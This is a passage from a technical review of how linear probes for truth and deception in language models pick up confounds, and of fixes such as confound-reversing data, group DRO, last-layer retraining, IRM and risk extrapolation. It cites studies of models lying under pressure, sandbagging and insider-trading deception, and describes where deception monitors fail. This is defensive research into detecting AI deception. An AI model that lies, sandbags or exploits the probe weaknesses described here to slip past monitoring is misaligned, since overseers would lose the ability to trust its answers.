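| Augmentation experiment, four added styles, four unseen styles | 0.979 | 0.983 |

The added styles improved AUROC by about 0.06 in both models, a useful gain but much smaller than the apparent recovery from chance. Sarcastic answers gained most, going from about 0.80 to 0.93 in both models. In the 27B model, most of the apparent recovery came from changing the layer. Kumar used layer 27 in the original experiment, then selected the layer again for the augmentation experiment and used layer 34, where the probe without added styles was already good. The paper explains the 27B discrepancy this way but gives no reason for the one at 4B, where the same kind of probe scored 0.675 on childlike answers in the original experiment and 0.998 in the augmentation experiment.

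All the styles also share a confound. An example's label depends on the system prompt, not on what the model said, and in 29% to 41% of the "deceptive" examples the model may have given the correct answer anyway. The probe scored these about as high as real lies, with an AUROC of 0.998 or more for both kinds in both models, so it seems to detect that the model is working under a deceptive prompt. Kumar acknowledges this and notes that such a probe might still be useful for monitoring intent. But adding styles can't separate the prompt from the lie, because every style comes with the same honest and deceptive prompts. Pooling datasets at 0.8 similarly leaves the confound in place.

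### Adding examples that reverse a confound

Von Klinski and colleagues targeted compliance with instructions, the confound that most earlier lie detectors seemed to follow in their formatting test. They added training questions with a system prompt that demands the wrong answer, for example one telling the model always to say no when the correct answer is yes. The training set includes both answers to each of these questions, labelled by whether they are correct, and the correct answer is the one that disobeys the prompt. The obedient answer is also much more likely, with the models assigning it more than 99% of the two answers' combined probability. Ordinary true and false statements, affirmative and negated, make up the other two thirds of the data.

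The probe differs from its predecessors in several ways, so the full comparison doesn't show how much the added questions contributed. An appendix makes the changes one at a time on Llama 3.3 70B. In the persona tests, correct and false answers follow the same system prompt, such as one telling the model that it is a flat-earther. In the belief test, the prompt says that a character privately believes the false answer but doesn't specify the reply.

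| Change, each added to the row above | Shared persona prompt | Character's belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point: last token of a bare statement | 0.607 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| Read the end-of-turn token instead | 0.898 | 0.465 | 0.164 |
| Put the statements in a chat format | 0.885 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Add questions whose instructed answer is false | 0.975 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Add a third topic, chemical element symbols | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

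Reading the end-of-turn token accounts for most of the improvement on personas but barely changes the compliance score. The added questions then raise the compliance score from 0.105 to 1.000 and the persona score from 0.885 to 0.975. Adding the third topic after that makes almost no difference, so the gain doesn't depend on covering more topics.

The perfect compliance score is weaker evidence than the persona score because, as von Klinski and colleagues point out, they designed the questions to break that confound. The persona prompts are further from the training data, since they describe characters and don't dictate answers. But the added questions introduced yes/no answers as well as the reversed correlation, and without a version that used ordinary yes/no questions, we can't tell how much the format contributed, even to the persona score.

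The improvement carries over to other models. On shared persona prompts, the full probe scored 0.900 on Gemma 3 27B and 0.988 on Gemma 4 31B, while the chat-format probe without the added questions scored 0.668 and 0.215. But on Gemma 3, a probe trained on a large set of paired truthful and dishonest answers did better, at 0.934, and the full probe scored only 0.693 when the persona was a wizard from the Harry Potter books.

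### One pooled probe or several targeted ones

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that deception takes many forms and that organizations should train probes for the forms they worry about instead of looking for one general probe. They built each probe by comparing the model's activations under an honest and a dishonest system prompt while it repeated the same facts. They wrote 57 pairs of prompts, 16 aimed at particular kinds of deception, such as evasion, concealment or fabricated evidence. They then tested the resulting probes on ten deception datasets with Gemma 2 9B.

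A probe trained on a standard pair of prompts had a mean AUROC of 0.689. Using the best single pair, chosen on a small validation set, raised this to 0.721, and choosing the best targeted pair for each dataset raised it to 0.797. The largest gain was on a dataset where the model is pressured to lie about things it knows. The standard probe scored 0.374 there, which is worse than guessing, while a probe aimed at lying under pressure scored 0.697.

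The 0.797 is an upper bound rather than an estimate, because Natarajan and colleagues chose the pairs by their scores on the test datasets. Two checks suggest that the result isn't all luck. The probe that scored best on half of a dataset was also best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. They also generated a new dataset for each of the 16 kinds of deception, and the matching probe beat the standard one on 12 of them. But it was among the top three on only eight, so a probe's label is a rough guide to what it detects.

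These results show that one pair of prompts doesn't suit every dataset. They provide little evidence about pooling, because Natarajan and colleagues didn't train a probe on several pairs together. Their "universal" probe was the best of many probes, each trained on a single pair. Ying and colleagues did train jointly and found no clear drawback, but they tested only on familiar domains. To decide between the two approaches, an experiment would need to train a probe on all the prompt pairs except those aimed at the held-out kind of deception, then compare it with a targeted probe.

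Other evidence favors specialized probes. Kumar's probe for false answers to factual questions scored 0.147 in the 27B model on examples where the model contradicts its own beliefs, so what indicates deception in one dataset can indicate honesty in another. Pooling might average such opposing directions to almost nothing. Some tasks also give a linear probe little to find. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that truth directions fail on harder tasks because true and false examples remain entangled in the activations. One arithmetic probe scored only 0.59 on test data from its own task when the prompt asked the model to judge correctness. Including such a dataset in the pool adds examples but little information about truth.

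Using targeted probes requires knowing which kinds of deception to expect, and running many of them raises more false alarms. If 16 probes each flag 1% of honest answers and their errors are independent, about 15% of honest answers will set off at least one. Natarajan and colleagues found that several of their probes gave highly correlated scores, so the real figure and the benefit of running all 16 would both be lower. A pooled probe is the better default when the threat is unknown, but adding a targeted probe makes sense if the threat is known and labelled examples of it are available.

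### Whether number or variety matters more

The largest pool is in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which gathered 49 datasets covering 17 tasks. A logistic probe trained on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, was 82% accurate there but averaged 54% on eight other datasets. A difference-in-means probe fell from 77% to 51%. Training on the 41 datasets outside three held-out tasks gave about 70% accuracy on those tasks, 14 points better than training on one dataset. Asking the model whether an answer was correct gave 63% on the same eight datasets.

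An average of ten examples per dataset was enough for good performance, and going beyond 800 brought no significant gain, so the number of examples mattered much less than the range of datasets. But each dataset that Liu and colleagues added also added variety, so their experiment can't separate the effect of the number of datasets from that of their variety. Much of their pool may also have a confound, because GPT-4 Turbo wrote the false answers for many of the text-generation datasets and a probe could partly be detecting its style.

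Studies that vary one factor at a time suggest that variety in the training data helps. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different prompts, facts, layers and tokens. The pair of prompts explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, and the choice of training facts explained 2.5%. In Llama 3.3 70B, the shares were 71.0% and 4.5%. Von Klinski and colleagues found that adding a third topic barely helped, while adding one set of questions that reversed compliance helped a great deal. The detector with the most training examples scored 0.032 on their compliance test, so a large training set was not enough to ensure good performance.

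The same holds in the running example. Suppose a researcher collects datasets without looking at the confound, and each has a correlation of 0.8 or −0.8 with equal chance. The average of D correlations is typically about 0.8/√D from zero, so it takes 400 datasets to reach 0.04, where the difference in means starts to work. Two datasets are enough if the researcher deliberately chooses one of each kind. If positive correlations are more common than negative ones in the available datasets, as is likely when people build them in similar ways, the average won't approach zero, however many datasets the researcher collects.

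When a researcher suspects a particular confound, adding one dataset that reverses it helps more than adding many that repeat it. Adding more kinds of sources can still help with confounds that nobody has thought of, since each new kind might break one. Ying and colleagues recommend training on data that are as diverse as possible, but warn that this never guarantees coverage. One of the older detectors that von Klinski and colleagues tested illustrates this risk. It works by asking the model whether it has just lied and reading the activations at its reply. On Gemma 4, it scored at least 0.99 on all three of their confound tests, but only 0.171 when true and false answers followed the same persona prompt.

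## Weighting the worst-performing group

Pooling works when the collected data break the confound often enough. Many datasets already contain a few examples that break it, such as the 5% in each minority group of the running example, but plain training gives them too little influence. A researcher who can label the groups can give those examples more weight without collecting new data.

### Minimizing the largest group loss

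Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) replaces the average loss with the loss of whichever group does worst:

minimize over w and b: the maximum over groups g of L_g(w, b)

Here L_g is the average loss over the training examples in group g. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, introduced a training procedure for this objective. It keeps a weight q_g for every group, equal at the start, and repeats three steps:

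1. Multiply each q_g by exp(η L_g), where η is a step size.
2. Divide the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
3. Move w and b a small step downhill on the weighted loss, the sum of q_g L_g over the groups.

Suppose a probe relies on the confound and has a loss of 0.1 in each majority group and 2 in each minority group. All four weights start at 0.25, and η is 1. Multiplying the majority weights by exp(0.1) = 1.105 and the minority weights by exp(2) = 7.389, then dividing by the sum, gives each majority group a weight of 0.065 and each minority group 0.435. If the losses stayed the same, a second update would give 0.011 and 0.489.

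The losses change because step 3 changes the probe. The minority groups now have 87% of the group weight, and the confound disagrees with the label in all of these groups, so the probe's weight on the confound falls. If that weight falls below zero, the majority groups have the larger losses and regain group weight. In the running example, these two effects balance when all four groups have a weight of 0.25 and the probe ignores the confound.

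Sagawa and colleagues prove that the procedure converges when the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys) and the weights w are bounded. Logistic loss on a linear probe is convex, so the proof covers probes, but it applies to the average of w over all the steps rather than to the last w. They also prove that in the convex case some fixed set of group weights leads to the same solution, so for a probe, group DRO is a search for good group weights. This is useful because the right weights depend on how hard each group is, which the researcher doesn't know beforehand.

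### Equal weights or equal groups

A simpler method is to give every group the same total weight from the start, by weighting each example by one over its group's share of the data. Another is subsampling, which keeps all of the smallest group and draws equally many examples at random from each of the others. For 1,000 examples of the running example, the three options look like this:

| | Examples where confound and label agree | Examples where they disagree | Relative weight of a disagreeing example | Correlation after weighting | Half the difference in means |
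|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 900 | 100 | 1 | 0.8 | (1, 4) |
| Equal group weights | 900 | 100 | 9 | 0 | (1, 0) |
| Subsampling | 100 | 100 | 1 | 0 | (1, 0) |

With equal weights, half of the positive class has a confound coordinate of +5 and half has −5, so the average is zero. The same holds for the negative class, so the confound contributes nothing to the difference in means.

For a difference-in-means probe, weighting is better than subsampling because it uses all the data. The weighted average of each class is as precise as a plain average of 180 examples, while subsampling leaves 100 examples per class. For a logistic probe on separable data, subsampling is better because weighting may have no effect.

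### Why weights can have no effect

On separable data, a logistic probe converges to the max-margin solution, which requires a margin of at least 1 on every training example. The max-margin problem doesn't include the examples' loss weights.

With the logistic loss, weighting an example has less effect as training continues. At a large margin m the loss is close to e^−m, so multiplying it by 9 gives about e^−(m − 2.2), because the natural logarithm of 9 is about 2.2. Weighting an example by 9 is therefore roughly the same as subtracting 2.2 from its margin. That shift matters a lot when margins are around 2. As training continues, w grows and so do all the margins, and once they reach 100 the shift is only about 2% of the margin and hardly affects the direction of w.

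In the running example with a very large number of noise coordinates, the max-margin probe trained on all 1,000 examples gives a new exception a score of only 0.07, as before, and group weights don't change that. When the probe is trained on the 200 subsampled examples, it gets 0.33 from the core coordinate and nothing from the confound, so new examples from all four groups score about 0.33. Subsampling changes the solution because it removes 800 margin requirements. On the full data, the probe could avoid memorizing much of the majority by relying on the confound, but with equal groups, relying on the confound no longer reduces the memorization needed.

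Sagawa and colleagues saw this in experiments in their 2020 paper on overparameterization, discussed in the first section. In one experiment, which was close to probing, they passed the Waterbirds images (photographs of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto water or land backgrounds) through an image network with fixed weights. They expanded the network's output into up to 10,000 random features and fitted an unregularized logistic regression with equal group weights. The worst-group error was 26.6% with 90 random features, but 42.4% at best once there were enough features to fit every training example.

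They also trained whole networks on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits where hair colour is the label and gender is the confound. With equal group weights, worst-group error was 25.6% for the smallest network and more than 60% for the largest. Subsampling kept only 3.4% of the training images, but a large network trained on them had a worst-group error of 15.1%. Its average error was 11.1%, about the same as the small network's 11.3%, so discarding most of the data did not raise average error here.

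### Regularization and early stopping

Weighting matters again if something keeps the margins small. A strong L2 penalty does this by limiting the length of w, and early stopping does it by ending training before w has grown. In 2019, Sagawa and colleagues tested both on whole networks, using Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. The MultiNLI task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and negation words are the confound. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in percent.

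| | Waterbirds, plain | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, plain | CelebA, group DRO | MultiNLI, plain | MultiNLI, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings | 60.0 | 76.9 | 41.1 | 41.1 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| Strong L2 penalty | 21.3 | 84.6 | 37.8 | 86.7 | – | – |
| Early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 | 25.0 | 88.3 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

With default settings, the networks fitted the training data almost perfectly, and group DRO made no difference on CelebA and little on MultiNLI. But it gained 17 points on Waterbirds, so the theory that it has no effect on separable data doesn't always hold for networks that stop training before reaching the limit. On MultiNLI, early stopping helped but a stronger L2 penalty didn't.

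Regularization without group weighting made plain training worse on both image datasets. Similarly, in the running example, a very strong penalty pulls the probe toward (1, 4) in the unweighted data but toward (1, 0) with equal group weights. Adding a strong penalty to prevent overfitting may therefore make a probe rely more on a large confound, unless the groups are also balanced.

Even with regularization, models overfit small groups more than large ones. On Waterbirds, accuracy on the smallest group (56 waterbirds on land, out of 4,795 images) fell 15.4 points between training and test, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. To correct for this, Sagawa and colleagues added C/√n_g to each group's loss before taking the maximum, where n_g is the group's size and C is a tuned constant. With C = 2, a group of 50 examples gets an extra 0.28 and a group of 450 gets 0.09, so training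 concentrates on the smaller group until its loss is lower than the larger group's. This raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA.

After tuning each method, they compared group DRO with equal group weights. Group DRO did better on Waterbirds (91.4% to 88.0%) and CelebA (88.9% to 83.3%). On MultiNLI, group DRO got 77.7%, while equal weights got 64.8%, below plain training's 66.4%. They suspect that equal weighting overemphasized a rare group in MultiNLI at the expense of the others.

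### Retraining only the last layer

A network's last layer is a linear classifier on the activations below it, much like a probe. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, asked whether networks that rely on a confound have failed to learn the target concept or have learned it but weight it badly. They trained a network on Waterbirds images in which background and label always agreed. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, so the network had learned to recognize the birds but was still relying on the background.

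Their method, Deep Feature Reweighting, works as follows:

1. Train the whole network in the plain way.
2. Discard the last layer and keep the rest unchanged.
3. Draw a group-balanced subset from the validation data, keeping all of the smallest group.
4. Fit a logistic regression on the activations of this subset, with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, which sets many of them to zero.
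5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with ten random subsets and average the weight vectors.

The researcher tunes only the penalty strength. Averaging over ten subsets recovers some of the data that a single subsample discards. The results below are worst-group accuracies in percent. CivilComments is a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not, with mentions of identity groups as the confounds.

| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
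|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 74.9 | 46.9 | 65.9 | 55.6 |
| Subsampling, whole network | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 | – |
| Group DRO, whole network | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |
| Last layer retrained | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 |

Retraining one linear layer did about as well as training the whole network with group DRO, except on MultiNLI. It needed group labels only for the validation data, whereas group DRO needed them for the full training set. The drop in average accuracy ranged from 0.7 points on MultiNLI to 4.9 on CivilComments.

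In earlier work, retraining the last layer seemed to help even when the held-out data were as imbalanced as the training data. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, tested whether this was because gradient descent finds a better max-margin classifier on fresh examples. They found that retraining converges to the max-margin solution extremely slowly, and that the smallest training margin is a poor predictor of group accuracy. Retraining didn't improve on plain training when the held-out set had the same group balance as the training set, but worst-group accuracy rose sharply when the held-out set was better balanced. The benefit thus seems to come mainly from balanced data, which probes can use easily because balancing their training sets takes little effort.

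Balancing the classes can partly balance the groups. In the Waterbirds dataset, waterbirds are the rarer class, so giving both classes equal weight doubles the influence of the 56 examples of waterbirds on land. Hill and colleagues attribute the success of class-balanced retraining mainly to this side effect. In the running example, the classes are already balanced, so the method would change nothing.

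*Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) also found that retraining works best on examples the network hasn't trained on. Using unseen examples probably matters less for most probes, because the language model was never trained on the probe's labels.

A higher worst-group accuracy doesn't prove that the confound is gone, because retraining can move errors from one group to another. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) applied last-layer retraining to photographs of skin lesions, where the confound is a patch in the picture. Accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch rose from 64.4% to 85.8%, but accuracy on benign lesions without a patch dropped significantly, so overall accuracy fell slightly.

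The last layer may also be the wrong one to use. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, argue that networks sometimes discard useful information before the last layer, and they improved worst-group accuracy by selecting features from all layers. Developers can train a probe on any layer, so they can choose the layer and balance the groups at the same time.

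### Inferring the groups from a biased classifier

All of this requires labels for the confound. Just Train Twice avoids the need for them in the training data. It trains a classifier normally, then trains again with the examples the first classifier got wrong weighted by a constant λ. If the first classifier relies on the confound, most of its mistakes should come from the minority groups. In the running example, a probe that reads only the confound gets exactly the 100 exceptions wrong, and λ = 9 then reproduces equal group weights.

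This method doesn't work if the first probe classifies every training example correctly, as it can when the data is separable, because there are then no mistakes to upweight. The researcher has to regularize the first probe strongly, stop its training early, or use cross-validation to collect mistakes on examples held out from fitting.

Automatic feature reweighting weights examples by the probability p that the first classifier assigns to the correct class, rather than only by whether the classifier was wrong. It multiplies each example's weight by exp(−γp). With γ = 4, an example with p = 0.01 counts about 50 times as much as one with p = 0.99.

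Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Project-Probe-Aggregate*, combine a more biased first classifier with a different way of balancing the groups. They work with CLIP, a model that maps images and text into the same space of activations. In their main experiments they leave CLIP unchanged and fit linear classifiers on its image activations, so these classifiers are probes in the full sense. The method has three steps:

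1. Project. Take the text activations for the class names, such as "a photo of a waterbird", and remove those directions from the image activations. A classifier trained on what remains has lost much of the target concept and has to rely more on the confound.
2. Probe. Split each class into the examples that this classifier gets right and those it gets wrong. Fit a linear classifier that predicts which of the resulting groups an example belongs to, and during training add τ times the logarithm of each group's share to that group's score.
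3. Aggregate. Add up the weight vectors of the groups that belong to the same class, which leaves one weight vector per class.

In the running example, the shares are 0.45 and 0.05 and their logarithms are −0.8 and −3.0. With τ = 1, a minority group's score has a handicap of 2.2 during training, and the classifier learns larger scores to compensate. Without the handicap at test time, common and rare groups compete on equal terms. The weight vectors for the two positive groups point in opposite directions along the confound coordinate, so adding them cancels the confound. (Zhu and colleagues call the result optimal for the average of the group error rates. By Bayes' rule the exact optimum adds the exponentials of the scores, so adding the weight vectors is in general an approximation, though it does keep the probe linear.)

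These are worst-group accuracies, in percent, for linear classifiers on the larger of the two main CLIP models. The MetaShift task is to classify images as cats or dogs, with indoor or outdoor backgrounds as the confound.

| | Group labels in training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | no | 65.9 | 28.3 | 84.6 |
| Group DRO | yes | 90.8 | 88.3 | 93.9 |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | yes | 89.7 | 85.6 | 92.3 |
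| Automatic feature reweighting | no | 73.4 | 70.0 | 90.3 |
| Just Train Twice | no | 83.6 | 75.6 | 91.2 |
| Project-Probe-Aggregate | no | 87.2 | 90.4 | 94.8 |

The gains are larger on the smaller CLIP model, where worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 7.9% with a plain probe, 75.1% with group DRO and 84.3% with Project-Probe-Aggregate. Average accuracy fell from 93.5% to 88.3%. In an ablation on the same model, the score adjustment without the projection gave worst-group accuracy of 81.6% on Waterbirds and 70.0% on CelebA. Adding the projection raised these to 84.3% and 91.1%, and using the true groups instead of inferred ones gave 86.8% and 91.5%. The inferred groups were therefore nearly as useful as the true ones, even though only 44.3% of the Waterbirds examples marked as minority belonged to the worst group, compared with 24.1% for Just Train Twice.

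Zhu and colleagues trained without group labels, but they chose among models by worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires labels for the confound there. BAR, a set of action photographs, has no validation data, so they used the last checkpoint. On that set, their method beat a plain probe by 21.9 points on the smaller model but only 2.5 on the larger one.

Another way to infer groups is to compare datasets. Han and Zou (2024), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference*, train a classifier whose output predicts the label well in the training data but has a different relationship to the label in a comparison dataset. Suppose the confound in the running example agrees with the label in 90% of training examples and 70% of comparison examples. An output that follows the confound meets both conditions, but one that follows the core coordinate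 fails the second because its relationship to the label is the same in both datasets. Han and Zou report that later training with the inferred groups works almost as well as training with real group labels. Their method can also use unlabelled comparison data, but it can't isolate a confound whose link to the label never changes.

### Evidence for probes on language models

No published study appears to have tested group DRO, last-layer retraining with balanced groups or Project-Probe-Aggregate on probes that detect concepts such as truth or deception in a language model's activations. Using them there means extrapolating from results on image and text classification. The closest text results are on MultiNLI and CivilComments, but those experiments fine-tuned the language model, BERT, on the same task before retraining its last layer.

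Last-layer retraining assumes that a model's features contain the needed information and that the classifier weights them wrongly. That assumption seems to hold for deception probes. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* trained a probe on role-played deception and tested it on deliberate underperformance, where it reached an AUROC of 0.606. A probe trained on the underperformance data reached 0.869 using only 100 directions taken from the role-play activations. On reports about insider trading, the two AUROCs were 0.706 and 0.936.

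Group weighting can correct such weights only if the training data include exceptions. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes truth probes whose training examples all come from settings where the model is supposed to answer truthfully. The true answer and the answer the task calls for are then the same in every example, so both minority groups are empty and there is nothing to upweight. When the task calls for a false answer, the probe's AUROCs for the true answer and for the prescribed answer add up to 1, so if the first is 0.2, the second is 0.8. Correcting such a probe requires new data, like the questions with false instructed answers that von Klinski and colleagues added.

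### Treating whole datasets as groups

When nobody has labelled the confound, a researcher can treat each source dataset as a group. Group DRO then looks for the mixture of datasets on which the probe does worst. In the running example, suppose the correlation is 0.8 in one dataset and 0 in another. As in the previous section, the difference in means for the pooled data misclassifies the minority groups. Group DRO with a strong L2 penalty does better because any weight the probe puts on the confound raises the loss in the second dataset. The procedure therefore shifts all the group weight to that dataset, and the probe's direction becomes (1, 0).

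Weighting the worst-performing dataset works only if some mixture of the datasets removes the correlation between the confound and the label. With correlations of 0.8 and 0.4, the hardest mixture is the second dataset alone, and the probe still relies on the confound. If the correlation is 0.8 in every dataset, all the losses are equal and weighting has no effect on the confound. This may partly explain why group DRO did no better than plain training in DomainBed, where the domains served as groups.

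A dataset that no probe can learn is a more serious risk. The example below comes from reasoning about the update rule, not from an experiment. Suppose one of four datasets has random labels. Its loss can't fall below 0.69 on new examples, while the others reach 0.1. With a step size of 1, its weight grows by a factor of exp(0.59) relative to each of the others at every update, and after ten updates it has about 99% of the total weight. Any confident prediction on random labels raises the loss, so the probe that minimizes the largest loss gives every example in that dataset a score of zero. If the dataset's activations vary in the same directions as the others', the probe becomes useless on all four. With enough coordinates, the probe may memorize the random labels instead.

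Swapped labels can have the same effect, because a probe can't have a loss below 0.69 on both a dataset and a copy of it with the labels swapped. Plain pooling is much less sensitive to them. If one of ten equal-sized datasets has swapped labels, the difference in means on the core coordinate shrinks by a fifth and keeps its sign.

Before combining datasets, a researcher can fit a separate probe to each one and leave out any dataset whose probe is near chance on held-out examples. The arithmetic task from the previous section would fail this check. A researcher can also cap the weights, or subtract from each dataset's loss the loss that its own probe achieves, so that a dataset doesn't get too much weight just because it is hard.

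Swapped labels are harder to catch, because a probe fitted to the swapped dataset alone works well. A probe trained on the other datasets will score below 0.5 on the swapped one, but it will also score below 0.5 on a correctly labelled dataset that reverses a confound, and that kind of dataset is the most valuable to keep. Someone has to read the examples to tell the two apart.

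## Penalizing differences between environments

Weighting whole datasets fails when the confound's correlation with the label is high in all of them. But if the correlation is 0.9 in one dataset and 0.8 in another, the difference is still evidence that the confound is unreliable. Researchers can use that evidence by adding a penalty to the training objective for differences in the probe's behavior between environments.

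### Invariant risk minimization

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, proposed looking for features on which one classifier is optimal in every environment. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) chooses a feature map Φ and a classifier c to

minimize the sum over environments of R_e(c∘Φ), subject to c being the best classifier on Φ in every environment e.

R_e is the average loss in environment e, and c∘Φ means that c is applied to the features. A confound violates the condition because the best classifier gives it more weight in environments where it matches the label more often.

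Solving this exactly would take a separate optimization for each environment inside the main one. The practical version, IRMv1, replaces the classifier with multiplication by a number s, fixed at 1, and penalizes any environment in which changing s would change the loss:

minimize the sum over environments of R_e(f) + λ × (derivative of R_e(s·f) with respect to s, at s = 1)²

Here f is the model's score and λ is the strength of the penalty. A positive derivative means the scores are too large for that environment, and a negative one means they are too small. If a probe relies on the confound, its scores tend to be too small where the confound is more accurate and too large where it is less accurate.

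When the activations are fixed, f(x) is w·x and only w is trained. Arjovsky and colleagues proved that for linear features and a linear classifier, the full condition then reduces to w·∇R_e(w) = 0 in every environment, where ∇R_e is the gradient of the loss. IRMv1 penalizes this same derivative. The condition gives only one equation per environment, however many weights the probe has. With 8,192 coordinates and ten datasets, the solutions form a surface with more than 8,000 dimensions, and the choice among them depends on the training loss.

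Squaring a derivative estimated from a finite sample overstates the square of the true derivative on average. Arjovsky's thesis, *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021), avoids this by multiplying derivatives from two separate batches of the same environment. For a probe, two halves of each dataset would work as the batches.

### Two solutions with no penalty

The running example shows how IRM can lead to the wrong solution. Suppose the confound's correlation with the label is 0.9 in one environment and 0.8 in the other, so that the two agree in 95% and 90% of examples. Suppose also that the variance of the core coordinate's noise is 0.5 instead of 0.01, so that its sign is right 92% of the time. The loss is the squared error (w·x − y)², which keeps the algebra short.

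With weight w₁ on the core coordinate and w₂ on the confound, the derivative in an environment with correlation ρ is

2 × [1.5w₁² + 25.25w₂² − w₁ + 5ρw₂(2w₁ − 1)].

For this to be zero in both environments, the term with ρ has to vanish, so either w₂ = 0 or w₁ = 0.5. Setting w₂ to zero gives the weights (0.667, 0), which is the probe we want. Setting w₁ to 0.5 gives (0.5, 0.070), which uses the confound. (Two more solutions, all weights zero and a negative confound weight, have higher losses.)

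The core-only probe has a loss of 0.333 in both environments. The probe that also uses the confound has losses of 0.18 and 0.22, a mean of about 0.20. Neither probe incurs a penalty, so the objective is lower for the one that uses the confound. On a typical minority example, the confound cancels most of the core coordinate's contribution to that probe's output, leaving an average margin of 0.5 − 0.35 = 0.15 against noise with a standard deviation of 0.36. It classifies about 66% of minority examples correctly, compared with 92% for the core-only probe.

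Adding environments that differ only in the correlation doesn't help, because once w₁ is 0.5, the correlation drops out of the equation and the penalty is zero. A third environment in which the confound coordinate has twice the variance would help, because the derivative there is 0.25. Researchers who standardize each dataset separately may therefore remove variation that the penalty depends on.

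Whether IRM improves on plain training depends on the noise in the core coordinate. These are minority-group accuracies when λ is very large:

| Variance of core noise | Plain training | IRM | Core coordinate only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 60% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 66% | 92% |

With little noise, the core-only probe has the lower loss and IRM selects it. With a variance of 0.5, IRM's probe is flawed but much better than plain training's. In the middle row, IRM does worse than plain training, raising the confound's weight from 0.069 to 0.089 and lowering the core weight from 0.59 to 0.5.

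*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) contains a counterexample with the same structure. It has two inputs, each +1 or −1. The first differs from the label in 10% of examples in every environment. The second is the confound, which differs from the label in 20% of examples in one training environment and 25% in the other. The confound is reversed in the test environment, where it differs from the label in 90% of examples. The loss is half the squared error.

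| | Weight on stable input | Weight on confound | Loss when the confound reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| IRM with a scale factor only | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Full IRM | 0.80 | 0 | 0.18 |

Full IRM excludes the confound because it allows any classifier on the features, including nonlinear ones, and requires the same one to be optimal in every environment. The version with a scale factor imposes a much weaker requirement, and Kamath and colleagues prove that it can fail even with infinitely many training environments. In this case, all three predictors make the same yes/no predictions, so the failure harms only their confidence. In the noisier running example, it also reduces accuracy.

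Kamath and colleagues also give a case in which the practical version of IRM works. The stable input disagrees with the label in 25% of examples, while the confound disagrees in 10% of examples in one training environment and 20% in the other. Plain training follows the confound and is wrong 90% of the time when the confound reverses, but both versions of IRM find the stable input. Kamath and colleagues still call IRM extremely fragile to sampling, because a predictor that is invariant in the whole population usually won't be exactly invariant in a finite dataset.

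### Equalizing the losses

Risk extrapolation starts from the losses instead. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) defines a version called V-REx:

minimize the sum over environments of R_e(w) + β × (variance of R_e(w) across environments)

With fixed activations, the objective stays the same and only w changes. As β grows, any solution with unequal losses becomes prohibitively expensive.

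Unlike group DRO, risk extrapolation can give an environment a negative weight. This lets it cover environments outside the range of the training data, hence the name. In the running example, multiplying the loss at a correlation of 0.8 by 9 and subtracting 8 times the loss at 0.9 gives the exact loss at a correlation of zero. Extrapolating also magnifies sampling error. If the losses on the two datasets are equally precise, the standard error of the extrapolated loss is about 12 times as large as theirs. *Towards out of distribution generalization for problems in mechanics* (2022) reports that V-REx's variance penalty is easier to optimize than the version with explicit negative weights.

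V-REx finds the core-only probe in the running example. The two environments contain the same groups in different proportions, so their losses can be equal only if majority and minority examples have the same average loss. With squared loss, this requires w₂ = 0 or w₁ = 1, and the best probe that meets either condition is (0.667, 0).

This works because the core coordinate is equally noisy in both environments. Suppose instead that its noise variance is 0.5 where the correlation is 0.9 and 1.0 where the correlation is 0.8. The core-only probe now has a higher loss in the second environment, so V-REx penalizes it. With a very large β, the resulting weights are about (0.16, −0.014) and the mean loss is 0.84, compared with 0.43 for the best core-only probe. Majority-group accuracy in the first environment falls from 92% to 78% because the negative weight on the confound pushes predictions away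 from the correct label.

This matters for probes because real datasets often differ in difficulty. If one dataset contains blatant lies and another contains half-truths, a good deception probe should have a higher loss on the half-truths. *Risk Variance Penalization* (Xie, Ye and colleagues, 2020) proposes a slightly modified variance penalty and a theoretical rule for tuning its strength. Its experiments show that the modified penalty can find an invariant predictor, but only under certain conditions.

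### Matching means and covariances

A third approach penalizes differences in the features themselves. For two environments A and B with feature means μ_A and μ_B and covariance matrices C_A and C_B, the penalty is

‖μ_A − μ_B‖² + ‖C_A − C_B‖²,

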